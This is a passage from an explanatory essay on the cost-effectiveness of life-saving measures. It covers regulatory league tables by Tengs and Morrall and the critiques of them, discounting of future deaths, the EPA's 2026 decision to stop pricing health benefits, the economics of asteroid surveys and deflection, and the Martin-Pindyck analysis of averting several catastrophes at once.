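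Moving a small sum from one measure to another can save many more years of life. Emission controls at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per life-year, so $45,000 spent on them saves about three days of life. The same $45,000 would have paid to screen the 20 per cent of black newborns whom doctors were not yet testing for sickle cell anaemia, and would have saved 192 life-years.

Tengs also tried other ways of choosing among ten of the measures, with a budget equal to the $210 million a year that the country was spending on them.

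| How to spend $210 million | Life-years saved |
|---|---|
| As the country did at the time | 7,645 |
| Measures that save the most life-years first | 8,357 |
| Cheapest measures first | 8,367 |
| Measures that reach the most people first | 8,999 |
| Lowest cost per life-year first | 9,325 |

The best use of a fixed budget can still include measures that fail a cost-benefit test. Tengs valued a life-year at a few hundred thousand dollars, so some measures in her best plan, which cost up to $600,000 per life-year, were not worth their cost. A government applying her value would have left out the measures that cost more than that per life-year and spent less than $21.4 billion.

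### Measures that cannot be split

Ranking measures by cost per life-year gives the same order as ranking them by benefit-cost ratio if every life-year has the same value. Either ranking gives the best result for a fixed budget if measures can be partly funded. In Tengs's ten-measure example, the budget runs out partway through heart transplants, so 61 per cent of the patients who need one get one. A flood barrier can't be divided this way, so the ranking may not give the best result when the choices include one.

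Suppose a government has a budget of 100 and can choose from three measures, each of which it must buy whole or not at all.

| Measure | Cost | Benefit | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 180 | 3.0 |
| Y | 50 | 140 | 2.8 |
| Z | 50 | 140 | 2.8 |

X ranks first because it has the best ratio of benefit to cost. Buying it leaves 40 of the budget of 100, which is too little for Y or Z, so the total benefit is 180. Buying Y and Z instead uses the whole budget and yields 280.

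If the government could buy parts of measures, it would take X and four-fifths of Y, for a benefit of 292. No combination of whole measures can have a larger benefit, so Y and Z together are close to the best possible result, and X alone is far from it. In general, choosing whole measures by rank never loses more than the benefit of the first measure that doesn't fit the budget. Ranking is therefore fairly safe for a long list of small measures. With a few large ones, the government should compare combinations, as with the segments of a dike ring.

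### Morrall's table

Morrall, an economist at OMB, had already published the most famous league table in *A Review of the Record* (1986). It ranked 44 federal rules by cost per life saved. Agencies had issued 26 of them, proposed ten and rejected eight. Most of his figures came from the agencies' own forecasts, but he lowered benefits that he thought they had exaggerated. For safety rules, he often assumed that a measure would prevent half of the accidents rather than all of them. He also treated preventing 50 hospital stays or two permanent disabilities as equal to preventing one death.

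*The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*, a clean copy of his table, includes these rules:

| Rule | Status in 1986 | Yearly risk of death before the rule | Lives saved per year | Cost per life saved (1984 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car steering columns, 1967 | Issued | 7.7 in 100,000 | 1,300 | $100,000 |
| Aircraft cabin fires, 1985 | Issued | 6.5 in 100 million | 15 | $200,000 |
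| Asbestos at work, 1972 | Issued | 3.9 in 10,000 | 396 | $7.4 million |
| Arsenic at work, 1978 | Issued | 1.8 in 1,000 | 11.7 | $92.5 million |
| Benzene from maleic anhydride plants, 1984 | Rejected | 1.1 in 1 million | 0.029 | $820 million |
| Formaldehyde at work, 1985 | Proposed | 6.8 in 10 million | 0.01 | $72 billion |

Studies at the time found that people would pay between $400,000 and $9.7 million per life saved to reduce their own risks. Ten of the 26 issued rules cost $19 million or more per life saved, and all ten were aimed at cancer. Among issued and proposed rules, the median cost per life saved was $500,000 for safety rules and $37.6 million for cancer rules. Morrall calculated that $1 billion could save 2,000 lives through safety rules or 27 through cancer rules.

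He attributed much of this difference to the law. Safety statutes generally required "reasonable" or "practicable" rules, while health statutes required absolute or nearly absolute protection. An agency that must remove almost all of a risk has to keep spending long after diminishing returns set in.

Morrall's figures are averages for whole rules, so they don't show how cost-effectiveness varies within a rule. A proposed rule on explosive grain dust would have cost $2.8 million per life saved. Most of the benefit came from large export grain elevators, while most of the cost came from small country ones, so a rule limited to the large elevators would have cost much less per life saved. Judging a rule only as a whole can mean paying for parts that aren't worth their cost, as can buying every available measure against a hazard.

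### Rules that nobody adopted

Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, criticized Morrall's table in a 1998 article. She pointed out that several of the worst rules had never taken effect because they cost too much, and that his estimates were consistently more pessimistic than the agencies'. By Morrall's figures, 22 of the 44 rules were not worth their cost. Donohue recounts in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting* (1999) that these corrections reduced the number to 11.

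The Tengs studies had a more serious version of the problem. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had put into effect only 11 of the 90 measures in the 1996 chapter that were its responsibility. The most expensive measure in the 1995 study, a chloroform control for pulp mills at $99 billion per life-year, had never been proposed. Some measures also appeared more than once, with very different costs. For example, two estimates for controlling arsenic at glass plants were $2.3 million and $51 million per life-year.

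This matters because money can't be redirected if it isn't being spent. Tengs testified that the study assumed only 20 of its 185 measures had not been implemented at all, so it must have treated at least 59 of the EPA's unadopted rules as partly in force. She replied that experts thought some firms had adopted such controls voluntarily. *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (Heinzerling 2002) objects that Tengs still hadn't identified the rules or explained why experts believed this. Few firms would volunteer to spend millions of dollars per life saved on benefits that go mostly to other people.

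But the imaginary spending on unadopted rules cannot explain most of the gain. The study estimates that its 139 government rules cost $4.11 billion a year in total, so the unadopted ones can't have accounted for more than that. Removing all $4.11 billion leaves 81 per cent of the budget. Because the best plan funds the most cost-effective measures first, the remaining money would save at least 81 per cent of the 1.23 million life-years, or about 990,000. That is still roughly 400,000 more than the country was saving, though duplicate entries and poor estimates could reduce the gain further.

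Tengs and Graham's life-year figures do not support the case for regulatory reform that Graham made to Congress. The figures implied that better spending could save 60,200 more lives a year, and Graham called the failure to save them "statistical murder". Heinzerling found that more than half of the possible gain lay in medicine, and less than 2 per cent could come from moving money among the EPA's own programmes. There was also no common budget to reallocate. If the EPA drops a rule, the factory keeps the money it would have spent on complying, and none of it goes to a hospital to screen newborns.

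Morrall's main finding, that the cost per life saved varies widely between rules, holds up better. Even among the rules that agencies issued, which his table separated from those they rejected, the 1978 arsenic rule cost nearly 1,000 times as much per life saved as the rule on steering columns. One point in favour of the issued rules is that those costing less than $2 million per life accounted for 89 per cent of the 5,381 lives saved each year, while the ten most expensive accounted for less than 4 per cent.

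Morrall (2003), in *Saving Lives*, replied that most of the specific criticisms rested on misrepresentations and mistakes. He extended the comparison to 76 rules issued between 1967 and 2001 and still found wide differences. Rules against accidents and heart disease remained more cost-effective than those against cancer.

More recent comparisons suggest that some health programmes in poorer countries gain years of healthy life much more cheaply than American measures do. DCP3, the third edition of *Disease Control Priorities*, gives costs per disability-adjusted life-year, which counts years lost to illness as well as to early death. Adding a syphilis test to HIV screening costs about $9 per year gained, male circumcision in sub-Saharan Africa about $10, and emergency obstetric care about $15. Tengs's median American measure cost thousands of times as much, although the two sets of figures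 aren't strictly comparable.

### Deaths decades away

Toxin controls prevent deaths that would occur many years after exposure. Morrall discounted future benefits at 10 per cent a year, and Tengs and Graham at 5 per cent, so preventing a death counted for less the later it would have occurred.

The choice of discount rate can decide whether a rule looks worthwhile. Suppose a rule costs $2 million for each death it prevents, but each death would have happened 30 years later.

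| Discount rate | Weight given to each death prevented | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | $2 million |
| 3% | 0.41 | $4.9 million |
| 5% | 0.23 | $8.6 million |
| 7% | 0.13 | $15.2 million |
| 10% | 0.06 | $34.9 million |

At a 10 per cent discount rate, this hypothetical rule costs almost as much per life saved as Morrall's median cancer rule. That rule cost 75 times as much per life saved as his median safety rule. If all the cancer deaths occurred 30 years later and all the accidental deaths were immediate, a 3 per cent discount rate would reduce the ratio to about 10. Cancer rules would still cost more per life saved on average, but many individual rules could pass a cost-benefit test.

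Heinzerling proposed a discount rate of zero, which cut the number of wasteful rules in Morrall's table from 11 to two. She argued that a person who dies of cancer in 30 years loses a whole life, not a quarter of one. Discounting also gives strange results over long periods. At 5 per cent, a billion deaths 500 years from now count for less than one death today. In an example from Sunstein and Rowell (2007), saving a life valued at $8 million in 100 years is worth about $580 today at a rate of 10 per cent.

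Morrall's 1986 article defended discounting future lives as well as costs. He argued that discounting only costs is absurd, because a rule that saved 100 lives in ten years would then rank above an equally expensive rule that saved 99 now. Tengs cited a related problem, the Keeler-Cretin paradox. If $1 million saves one life today, the same money invested at 5 per cent could save two in about 14 years and four in 28. Someone who did not discount future lives would therefore always wait and never save anyone.

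Heinzerling answered that the cost of saving a life also rises over time, and that nobody can prevent today's pollution later. The first point weakens the paradox, since waiting gains nothing if the cost of saving a life rises as fast as the money grows. The second is less convincing, because a government could still invest the money and prevent a different death later.

Donohue thought Heinzerling would have had a strong case for a discount rate between zero and 10 per cent. Trachtenberg gives a reason for a low rate. People will pay more for safety as they get richer, so the value of preventing a death should rise over time, which would offset some or all of the discounting. Van Dantzig likewise subtracted the growth rate of wealth behind the dikes from the interest rate. If the discount rate is 3 per cent and the value of a life grows by 1.5 per cent a year, preventing a death 30 years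 from now counts for about 64 per cent as much as preventing one today.

In 2023 the Office of Management and Budget lowered its standard discount rate to 2 per cent, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered it to restore its 2003 guidance, which uses 3 and 7 per cent. At 7 per cent, preventing a death 30 years from now counts for less than a quarter as much as it does at 2 per cent.

### What the totals leave out

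A cost per life-year ignores benefits other than longer life. Toxic chemicals can damage the lungs, the nervous system and fertility, and harm wildlife. Heinzerling notes that cancer is often the only fatal disease for which analysts can estimate a toxin's effect, so any other deaths it causes count as zero. Tengs replied that medical and safety measures have uncounted benefits too. That is true, but some of them, such as motorcycle helmets, have no environmental benefits, so the omission probably understates the value of pollution rules more.

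Some health effects are hard to price. An EPA analysis of arsenic in drinking water needed a monetary value for non-fatal bladder cancer, but nobody had estimated one, so the analysts used the value for chronic bronchitis. Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002) describe this case in *Pricing the Priceless* and conclude that cost-benefit analysis cannot do what its supporters claim for health and the environment.

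A break-even calculation can help when analysts can't price some of a rule's benefits. Suppose a rule costs $50 million a year and prevents three deaths, which the US government would value at $42.6 million. The rule is worth its cost if the unpriced benefits are worth at least $7.4 million a year. Officials may still disagree about whether they are, but they no longer need an exact price for each illness or damaged river. Cost estimates can also be wrong. Morrall observed that firms often find unexpected ways to comply more cheaply.

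Fairness is harder to handle, because saving the most lives in total can still leave a few people in great danger. Workers covered by the 1978 arsenic rule faced a yearly risk of death of 1.8 in 1,000, or about 1 in 13 over a 45-year career. Aircraft passengers covered by the cabin fire rule faced a risk almost 28,000 times smaller. A government that only maximised lives saved per dollar would protect the passengers but not the workers.

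Heinzerling and Ackerman add that people judge equal risks differently depending on who chose them. By their figures, a day of skiing, a day of construction work and drinking 20 litres of water at the old arsenic limit carry about the same risk of death. Skiers choose their risk, builders have less choice, and families drinking from the public supply have hardly any. Counting life-years raises another question of fairness because it gives more weight to saving the young than the old. Tengs said that five extra years count the same whoever receives them. Heinzerling replied that the people with only five years to gain are mostly the old and the sick.

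One answer is to set a maximum risk for any individual and then spend the rest of the money where it saves the most lives. Dutch law, for example, limits each person's yearly risk of dying in a flood to 1 in 100,000. The arsenic workers' risk was 180 times as high. Such a limit may save fewer lives in total, but a government can calculate how many fewer, and it still has reason to meet the limit as cheaply as possible.

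### Air pollution benefits without a price

On 12 January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, which damage the heart and lungs, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The change came with a rule on gas turbines. GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reports that the rule weakened limits on pollution from power plants.

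The EPA argued that its earlier figures gave the public "a false sense of precision". A spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that the agency still considers health effects, and its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said it would still consider lives saved. An estimate of deaths prevented, even without a dollar value, would let readers work out a cost per life saved. But Health Policy Watch's *Monetary cost of air pollution's health impacts dropped from EPA assessments* reports that the turbine rule came with no analysis of health benefits.

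Uncertainty justifies publishing a range instead of a single figure, but not withholding the estimate altogether, especially when the estimated benefits are far larger than the costs. Newsday reports that under President Biden the EPA expected a rule on fine particles to prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths by 2032 and to yield as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. Even if the $77 figure were ten times too high, the benefits would be more than seven times the costs.

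The EPA's argument resembles Heinzerling and Ackerman's objection to artificial prices, although they wanted stronger environmental protection. But Graham, who ran OMB's regulatory review office from 2001 to 2006, argues in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* that cost-benefit analysis helped protect valuable life-saving rules in a pro-business administration. An official defending a rule with a known dollar cost is in a weaker position without an estimate of what the rule is worth.

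Outside researchers have continued to make such estimates. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* put the air-quality benefits lost by repealing standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion, in addition to lost climate benefits. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, criticise the agency's decision to stop pricing health benefits. Hubbell had led the EPA team that built its software for estimating the benefits of cleaner air. According to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), the EPA has said it will resume pricing health benefits once its updated models meet "rigorous" standards.

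## Asteroid surveys

Pollution and accidents kill people every year, so regulators can check at least some of their estimates against death records. But no asteroid large enough to disrupt the world's climate has struck in recorded history. Such an impact happens about once in 500,000 years, so an official who ignored every hazard with a yearly probability below 1 in 100,000 would never consider it. Comparing the costs and benefits of protective measures favors asteroid surveys, because telescopes are cheap compared with the harm an impact could do.

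### Size, frequency and harm

A near-Earth object is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it into the Earth's neighbourhood. Stokes, Barbee and colleagues (2017), in *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization*, estimated for NASA how many there are and how often they hit. The table adds a figure for the largest objects from Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*

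| Diameter | Number near Earth | Average time between impacts | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m or more | About 500,000 | 1,000 years | Destruction of a city |
| 140 m or more | About 25,000 | 20,000 years | Damage across a continent |
| 1 km or more | About 934 | 500,000 years | Worldwide disruption of the climate |
| 10 km or more | Very few | 150 million years | Mass extinction |

The impact interval for 140 m asteroids is a rough calculation that assumes every object is equally likely to hit. An asteroid 50 to 60 m wide exploded over Siberia in 1908 and flattened 800 square miles of forest. It killed few people, but the Darden School of Business notes that the same explosion over New York or Shanghai would have killed millions.

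Newberry uses a 1992 NASA estimate that the impact of an object between 1 and 10 km wide could kill a quarter of humanity, or about 1.9 billion people. With one such impact every 500,000 years, the expected loss is 1.9 billion ÷ 500,000, or 3,800 deaths a year. The US government values a life at $14.2 million, which makes the expected loss $54 billion a year. Each person's yearly risk of dying this way is about 1 in 2 million, roughly eight times the risk from the aircraft cabin fires in Morrall's table.

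The death toll is the least certain of these figures, since nobody has observed such an impact. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the expected loss would still be 380 deaths a year. The frequencies are much more certain because astronomers can count the objects. Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid Detection* (2013) contrasts asteroids in this respect with other possible global catastrophes, such as nuclear war.

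### Why detection comes first

A survey gives astronomers an object's orbit, from which they can calculate whether it will hit the Earth in the coming decades. The survey does not stop an impact, but a government needs this information to decide whether to push the object off course or move people out of the way.

Early discovery also makes deflection easier. In a simplified calculation that ignores the curve of the orbit, changing an asteroid's speed by 2 cm per second shifts its position by about 6,300 km after ten years, roughly the radius of the Earth. With one year's warning, the same shift requires a speed change ten times as large. Engineers also need time to build the spacecraft. *The Deflector Selector* (2018) notes that a deflection technology is useless if it cannot be developed between detection and impact. Even evacuation needs notice, and *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's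 Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors* (2026) says a meaningful response requires months to years of warning.

Economists call the benefit of learning something before a decision the *value of information*. It is the expected net benefit of choosing with the information, minus that of the best choice without it. Information that could not change the decision has no value in this sense. The same reasoning applies to a household deciding whether to check its flood risk.

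Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an undiscovered asteroid will hit in the next 50 years and cause $1 trillion in losses. A deflection mission costs $2 billion to prepare and works 80 per cent of the time. A survey costs $100 million and has a 90 per cent chance of finding the asteroid in time, if there is one.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
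| Prepare the mission without a survey | $2 billion | $800 million | −$1.2 billion |
| Survey, but never prepare a mission | $100 million | $0 | −$100 million |
| Survey, and prepare the mission only if needed | $102 million | $720 million | $618 million |

The second plan fails even under the table's favorable assumption that somebody will notice the asteroid in time without a survey. In the last plan, the government has only a 9 in 10,000 chance of paying for the mission, which adds less than $2 million to the expected cost. The survey's information is worth about $718 million, well above its $100 million cost. The mission without a survey breaks even only if the chance of an impact is at least 1 in 400, while the whole plan with a survey breaks even at about 1 in 7,200.

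An analyst who judged the survey and the mission separately would reject both, as with the equal segments of a dike ring. But the government can pay for the cheap survey now and put off paying for the expensive mission, which it will probably never need.

### Two studies for NASA

NASA has twice asked a team of specialists whether to extend the search to objects smaller than 1 km. The first team reported in NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003), and Stokes and colleagues updated its work in 2017. Both teams estimated how many objects there are of each size and how much damage one would do. They simulated how many objects various telescopes would find, allowing for clouds and the brightness of the sky, and compared the cost of each system with how much it would reduce the risk.

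| | 2003 study | 2017 study |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties per year without a new survey | 300 | 180 |
| Share from large impacts with global effects | 30% | 95% |
| Share from tsunamis | 53% | About 1% |
| Share from smaller impacts on land | 17% | About 5% |
| Casualties per year after the survey | Under 30 | Under 80 |
| Cost of suitable systems | $236–397 million | $750 million–$2 billion |
| Time needed | 7–20 years | 9–25 years |

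Both studies recommended finding 90 per cent of the potentially hazardous objects over 140 m wide, and both concluded that the benefits far exceeded the costs. The 2017 study valued the risk of 180 casualties a year at $757 million a year, or about $4.2 million per casualty. Cutting casualties to 80 a year would therefore be worth about $420 million a year, enough to repay even a $2 billion survey in about five years.

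That calculation counts a risk as removed once astronomers have catalogued the object. The 2003 study acknowledges that a catalogue "does not actually eliminate the hazard of impact". If the survey finds nothing on a collision course, people learn that they were safer than they thought, but the survey has saved no lives. If it finds something, the benefit depends on whether a government can do anything about it.

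Newberry includes this step. His formula is

cost per life saved = cost ÷ (probability of impact × deaths × chance that early detection averts them).

He sets the last term at 1 in 20, as a cautious placeholder rather than an estimate. At that rate, the $420 million a year in the 2017 study falls to $21 million, and a survey would take between 36 and 95 years to repay its cost. At 1 in 2, it would take between four and ten years. The chance that later deflection or evacuation succeeds therefore matters as much to the case for a survey as the number of asteroids does.

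A 2022 test provided some evidence that deflection can work. NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 m wide that posed no threat, and changed its orbit. But an equally dense asteroid 1 km wide would have about 240 times the mass, so the same push would hardly move it.

### Large asteroids or small ones

The 2003 team thought tsunamis were the main danger, with the worst damage coming from objects about 200 m wide. Congress made the 140 m goal law in 2005. Better damage estimates have since lowered the calculated tsunami risk to almost zero, so the goal now has a different justification. By the 2017 figures, impacts too small to have global effects account for only about 5 per cent of the remaining loss, or $38 million a year. Most of the benefit comes from any larger asteroids that the survey happens to find.

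The expected number of deaths depends on how many large asteroids remain undiscovered. If 5 per cent of the 934 are undiscovered, the chance that one of these will hit the Earth is 1 in 10 million a year, and the expected loss is 190 deaths a year. If only ten are undiscovered, the expected loss is about 40 deaths a year. Newberry reports that, if the best population models are right, astronomers have already found them all, and the remaining risk reflects doubt about the models.

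Palley, Jose and colleagues more recently reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which asteroids matter. Their paper, *Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection Technologies to Prevent Catastrophic Impacts on Earth*, accepted for publication by *Management Science*, uses a decision tree with more than 200 branches. According to the Darden School of Business, where one of the researchers teaches, they found that asteroids over 500 m wide pose less total threat than those of 140 m or less. Large asteroids are rare, and astronomers have found almost all of them but almost none of the estimated 150,000 smaller ones.

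Researchers compared the costs and benefits of two telescopes for finding asteroids. The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile would cost about $700 million to build and operate, and NEO Surveyor, a space telescope, would cost another $800 million. The result depended most on the value placed on a life. Rubin was worth its cost at any value above $1.18 million per life, and adding NEO Surveyor was worthwhile above $3 million. If saving lives were the only benefit, these thresholds would imply that Rubin saves about 590 lives on average and NEO Surveyor another 270. NEO Surveyor adds less because it finds some of the same asteroids as Rubin.

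Both thresholds are far below $14.2 million, but Americans make up only about 4 per cent of the world population that the telescopes protect. If the US government valued each American life at $14.2 million and ignored everyone else, it would in effect value the average victim at about $600,000, and neither telescope would be worth its cost. To justify funding either one, the United States would have to count foreign lives too or persuade other countries to share the cost.

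Stokes and colleagues and Palley and colleagues both favor more searching, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Palley and colleagues believe that nearly all large asteroids are already known. If so, most of the benefit in Stokes and colleagues' 2017 study disappears, and the case for more searching depends on Palley and colleagues' higher estimate of the danger from small asteroids.

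### The first billion and the next

The first surveys looked for objects over 1 km wide, which are the brightest and most destructive. Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of them by 2008, and the agency was close to that goal by 2009, according to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010). The National Academies put NASA's spending on the search at that time at about $4 million a year. Newberry's figures, which cover all spending up to about 2019, show that returns diminish quickly.

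| | Surveys up to about 2019 | Finding the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $600 million | $1.2 billion |
| Chance per century of an impact by an unknown object of 1–10 km | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Expected deaths per century | 380,000 | 16,000 |
| Cost per life saved, with a 1 in 20 chance of averting the harm | $31,600 | $1.5 million |

Newberry estimates that finding the remaining asteroids would cost $75,000 per life saved, but he leaves out the 1 in 20 chance he applied to the earlier surveys. Including it raises the cost to $1.5 million per life, almost 50 times the figure for those surveys. Finding the remaining asteroids would still be worth the cost if a life is valued at $14.2 million, though by a much smaller margin than the earlier surveys.

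He also calculates the value of past surveys, assuming that a 10 km asteroid has a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction. The surveys cost $18,000 per life saved if he counts 10¹⁴ future lives, but save about 500 million lives per dollar if he counts 10²⁷. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed number of future lives and on whether such tiny probabilities should count at all.

Astronomers have found less than half of the near-Earth objects over 140 m. Congress wanted 90 per cent of them found by 2020, but Golovich (2023), in *On the Need for a Near-Earth Object Characterization Constellation in Low-Earth Orbit*, reports that only about 35 per cent had been found by then and that reaching the goal would take 40 years at that pace. Astronomers knew of 11,167 in December 2024, according to Live in the Future, which is 45 per cent of the 25,000 that Stokes and colleagues estimated,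 or 32 per cent if the true number is 35,000. At the pace Golovich describes, the total would be just under 12,000 by the end of 2026, or about 47 per cent of 25,000, not counting any extra discoveries by the Rubin Observatory.

NEO Surveyor is meant to speed up the search for asteroids. Many of the undiscovered ones are as dark as charcoal or hidden in the Sun's glare, but they glow in infrared because the Sun heats them. According to *Startvorbereitung von NEO Surveyor*, the mission's aim is to find two-thirds of the objects over 140 m within five years. Dreier (2023) expects a nearly complete catalogue within ten years of launch, compared with at least 30 years using ground-based telescopes.

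The telescope will cost $1.2 billion, about twice the earlier estimate (Behind the Black, *NASA approves $1.2 billion asteroid-hunting space telescope*). If lives make up nearly all of the benefit, this cost raises the $3 million threshold of Palley and colleagues to about $4.5 million. JPL's *NASA's Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026) reported in May that engineers were assembling and testing the spacecraft for a launch no earlier than September 2027. Its sunshade was ready by late October, according to NASA (2026).

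NEO Surveyor's main benefit is finding asteroids sooner, since telescopes on the ground would eventually find most of the same ones. Suppose the $757 million yearly risk falls steadily to zero over ten years with the telescope and over 30 years without it. The difference adds up to about $7.6 billion before discounting, so the telescope breaks even if early detection gives at least a 16 per cent chance of averting the harm. This result depends on the disagreement about large and small asteroids. If only the 5 per cent of the risk that comes from smaller impacts is counted, the difference is less than $400 million, and the telescope would not pay for itself even if deflection always worked.

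### The alarm over 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid between 40 and 90 m wide. Astronomers soon calculated that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. When the probability reached about 1 per cent, it crossed the threshold for alerting other countries, an official of the European Space Agency (ESA) told CBS News. The International Asteroid Warning Network then issued its first threat notice, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026).

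NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) records the estimates that followed. The last two columns of the table are based on an invented example in which an impact would cause a $200 billion loss and a $1 billion mission would certainly prevent it. The mission would break even if the probability of impact were 0.5 per cent.

| Estimate made in February 2025 | Probability of impact | Expected loss | Mission worth its cost? |
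|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the month | 2.3% | $4.6 billion | Yes |
| 18 February | 3.1% | $6.2 billion | Yes |
| 19 February | 1.5% | $3 billion | Yes |
| 20 February | 0.28% | $560 million | No |
| Late in the month | 0.004% | $8 million | No |

The asteroid's path did not change during these weeks. Astronomers knew only roughly where it would be in 2032, and each new observation ruled out some of the possible positions. The probability of an impact is roughly the share of the remaining positions that lie on the Earth. As long as some of these positions do, ruling out others raises the probability.

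Suppose an asteroid's possible positions are spread evenly along a line 1 million km long. The Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so it covers 1.3 per cent of the line. New observations shorten the line to 400,000 km with the Earth still on it, and the probability of impact rises to 3.2 per cent. Further observations will shorten the line to 100,000 km. There is a one in four chance that the Earth will still be on it, which would raise the probability to 12.7 per cent, and a three in four chance that it will not, which would reduce the probability to zero. The average of these results, weighted by their chances, is 3.2 per cent, the same as before, so astronomers at that point had no reason to expect a rise rather than a fall.

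When an asteroid is going to miss, its estimated chance of impact should usually rise and then collapse. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) calls this a well understood pattern. The estimate of 3.1 per cent for 2024 YR4 was not a mistake, just as a dry day does not make a forecast of a 3 per cent chance of rain wrong. The estimate would be wrong if far more or far fewer than 3 in 100 such asteroids hit.

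The mission passed the cost-benefit test at a 3.1 per cent probability of impact, with an expected net benefit of $5.2 billion, but paying for it that day would have been a poor choice. Waiting for a definite answer, and paying only if the asteroid was going to hit, was worth about $6.2 billion, as long as the delay did not make the mission less likely to succeed. A few more nights of telescope observations cost almost nothing, and the possible impact was nearly eight years away.

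Waiting would have been harder if astronomers had not determined by April 2025 whether the asteroid would hit Earth, because it was then due to become too faint to observe until about June 2028. A government would have had to either start a mission that was probably unnecessary or lose three of the years left before the possible impact.

As the risk of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting the Earth vanished, the chance that it would hit the Moon in 2032 rose from 0.8 to about 4 per cent. The asteroid then faded from view. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* notes that such a strike could have affected satellites orbiting the Earth. In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid twice, which reduced the uncertainty more than 30-fold and showed that it would miss the Moon's centre by about 22,900 km. Without these observations, the risk to the Moon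 might have remained unresolved for more than two years, until 2028.

Better surveys will find more small asteroids and so raise more alarms about possible impacts. Stokes and colleagues expect a survey designed for objects over 140 m to give warning of 60 to 90 per cent of impacts by objects as small as 50 m. Officials will have to explain repeatedly to the public why a rising impact probability will most likely fall to zero.

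### When deflection is the danger

Trying to move an asteroid can cause harm. A push that is too weak may shift the point of impact from one country to another, and the country that launched the mission could be blamed. Aerospace Corporation's *Planetary Defense* treats such political risks alongside the technical ones. For large asteroids or short warnings, the most powerful tool is a nuclear explosive, so a government that keeps this tool ready must keep a nuclear weapon. Anyone who can steer an asteroid away from the Earth might also be able to steer one towards it. Newberry left deflection out of his main analysis partly because he worried that discussing it could spread dangerous information.

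After the surveys, the chance of an impact by an unknown asteroid of 1 to 10 km is about 1 in 12 million a year. At best, a permanent system for deflecting such asteroids would prevent all of these impacts. It would do more harm than good if its yearly chance of causing an equally deadly disaster, through misuse or accident, were greater than 1 in 12 million. Nobody can show that the chance of misuse is that small.

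This is a reason to search first and to build a system for large asteroids only if astronomers find one on a collision course. For most asteroids, a nearly complete catalogue should give enough warning to do that. But even a good survey may see comets from the outer solar system only months before they hit. Defending against them would mean keeping the dangerous equipment ready at all times to remove a risk that both NASA teams estimated at about 1 per cent of the total.

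## Several catastrophes at once

NEO Surveyor's $1.2 billion cost is a tiny share of American consumption. Removing the threat of pandemics or nuclear terrorism might cost several per cent of a society's consumption every year, indefinitely. At that scale, averting one catastrophe noticeably changes the value of averting another, so a government can no longer judge each measure on its own.

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed that society should sometimes leave a catastrophe possible even when averting it, considered separately, would bring more benefit than it costs. Most of the paper's results count against the all-or-nothing argument, though this one may seem to support it.

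They measure benefit by society's willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption it would permanently give up to eliminate a danger, and cost as the permanent tax on consumption that would pay for the measure. The comparison also depends on *relative risk aversion*, written η, which describes how much more an extra dollar matters when people are poorer. If consumption halves, an extra dollar becomes 2^η times as valuable, which is twice as valuable when η is 1, as with the household's logarithmic utility, and four times when η is 2. Estimates of η from studies of financial markets and whole economies are usually between 2 and 5.

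### Two catastrophes that are certain to happen

In Martin and Pindyck's simplest example, consumption today is 1. Two catastrophes will strike later unless society averts them, and each would halve consumption. Later consumption is therefore 0.25 if society averts neither, 0.5 if it averts one and 1 if it averts both. With η at 2, the utility of consuming C is −1/C. Welfare is today's utility plus later utility, with no discounting. Welfare is therefore negative, but this doesn't affect comparisons between the options.

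1. **Neither averted.** Welfare is −1 − 4 = −5.
2. **One averted.** If the measure were free, welfare would be −1 − 2 = −3. Giving up a share w of consumption in both periods changes this to −3/(1 − w), which equals −5 when w is 40 per cent. Society would therefore pay up to 40 per cent to avert either catastrophe.
3. **Both averted.** Welfare is −2/(1 − w), which equals −5 when w is 60 per cent. Society would pay 60 per cent to avert both, not 80 per cent.

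Suppose each measure costs 35 per cent of consumption, and a second measure takes 35 per cent of what the first leaves.

| Society averts | Consumption today | Later consumption | Welfare | Equivalent permanent rise in consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 | 0% |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 | 8% |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 | 6% |

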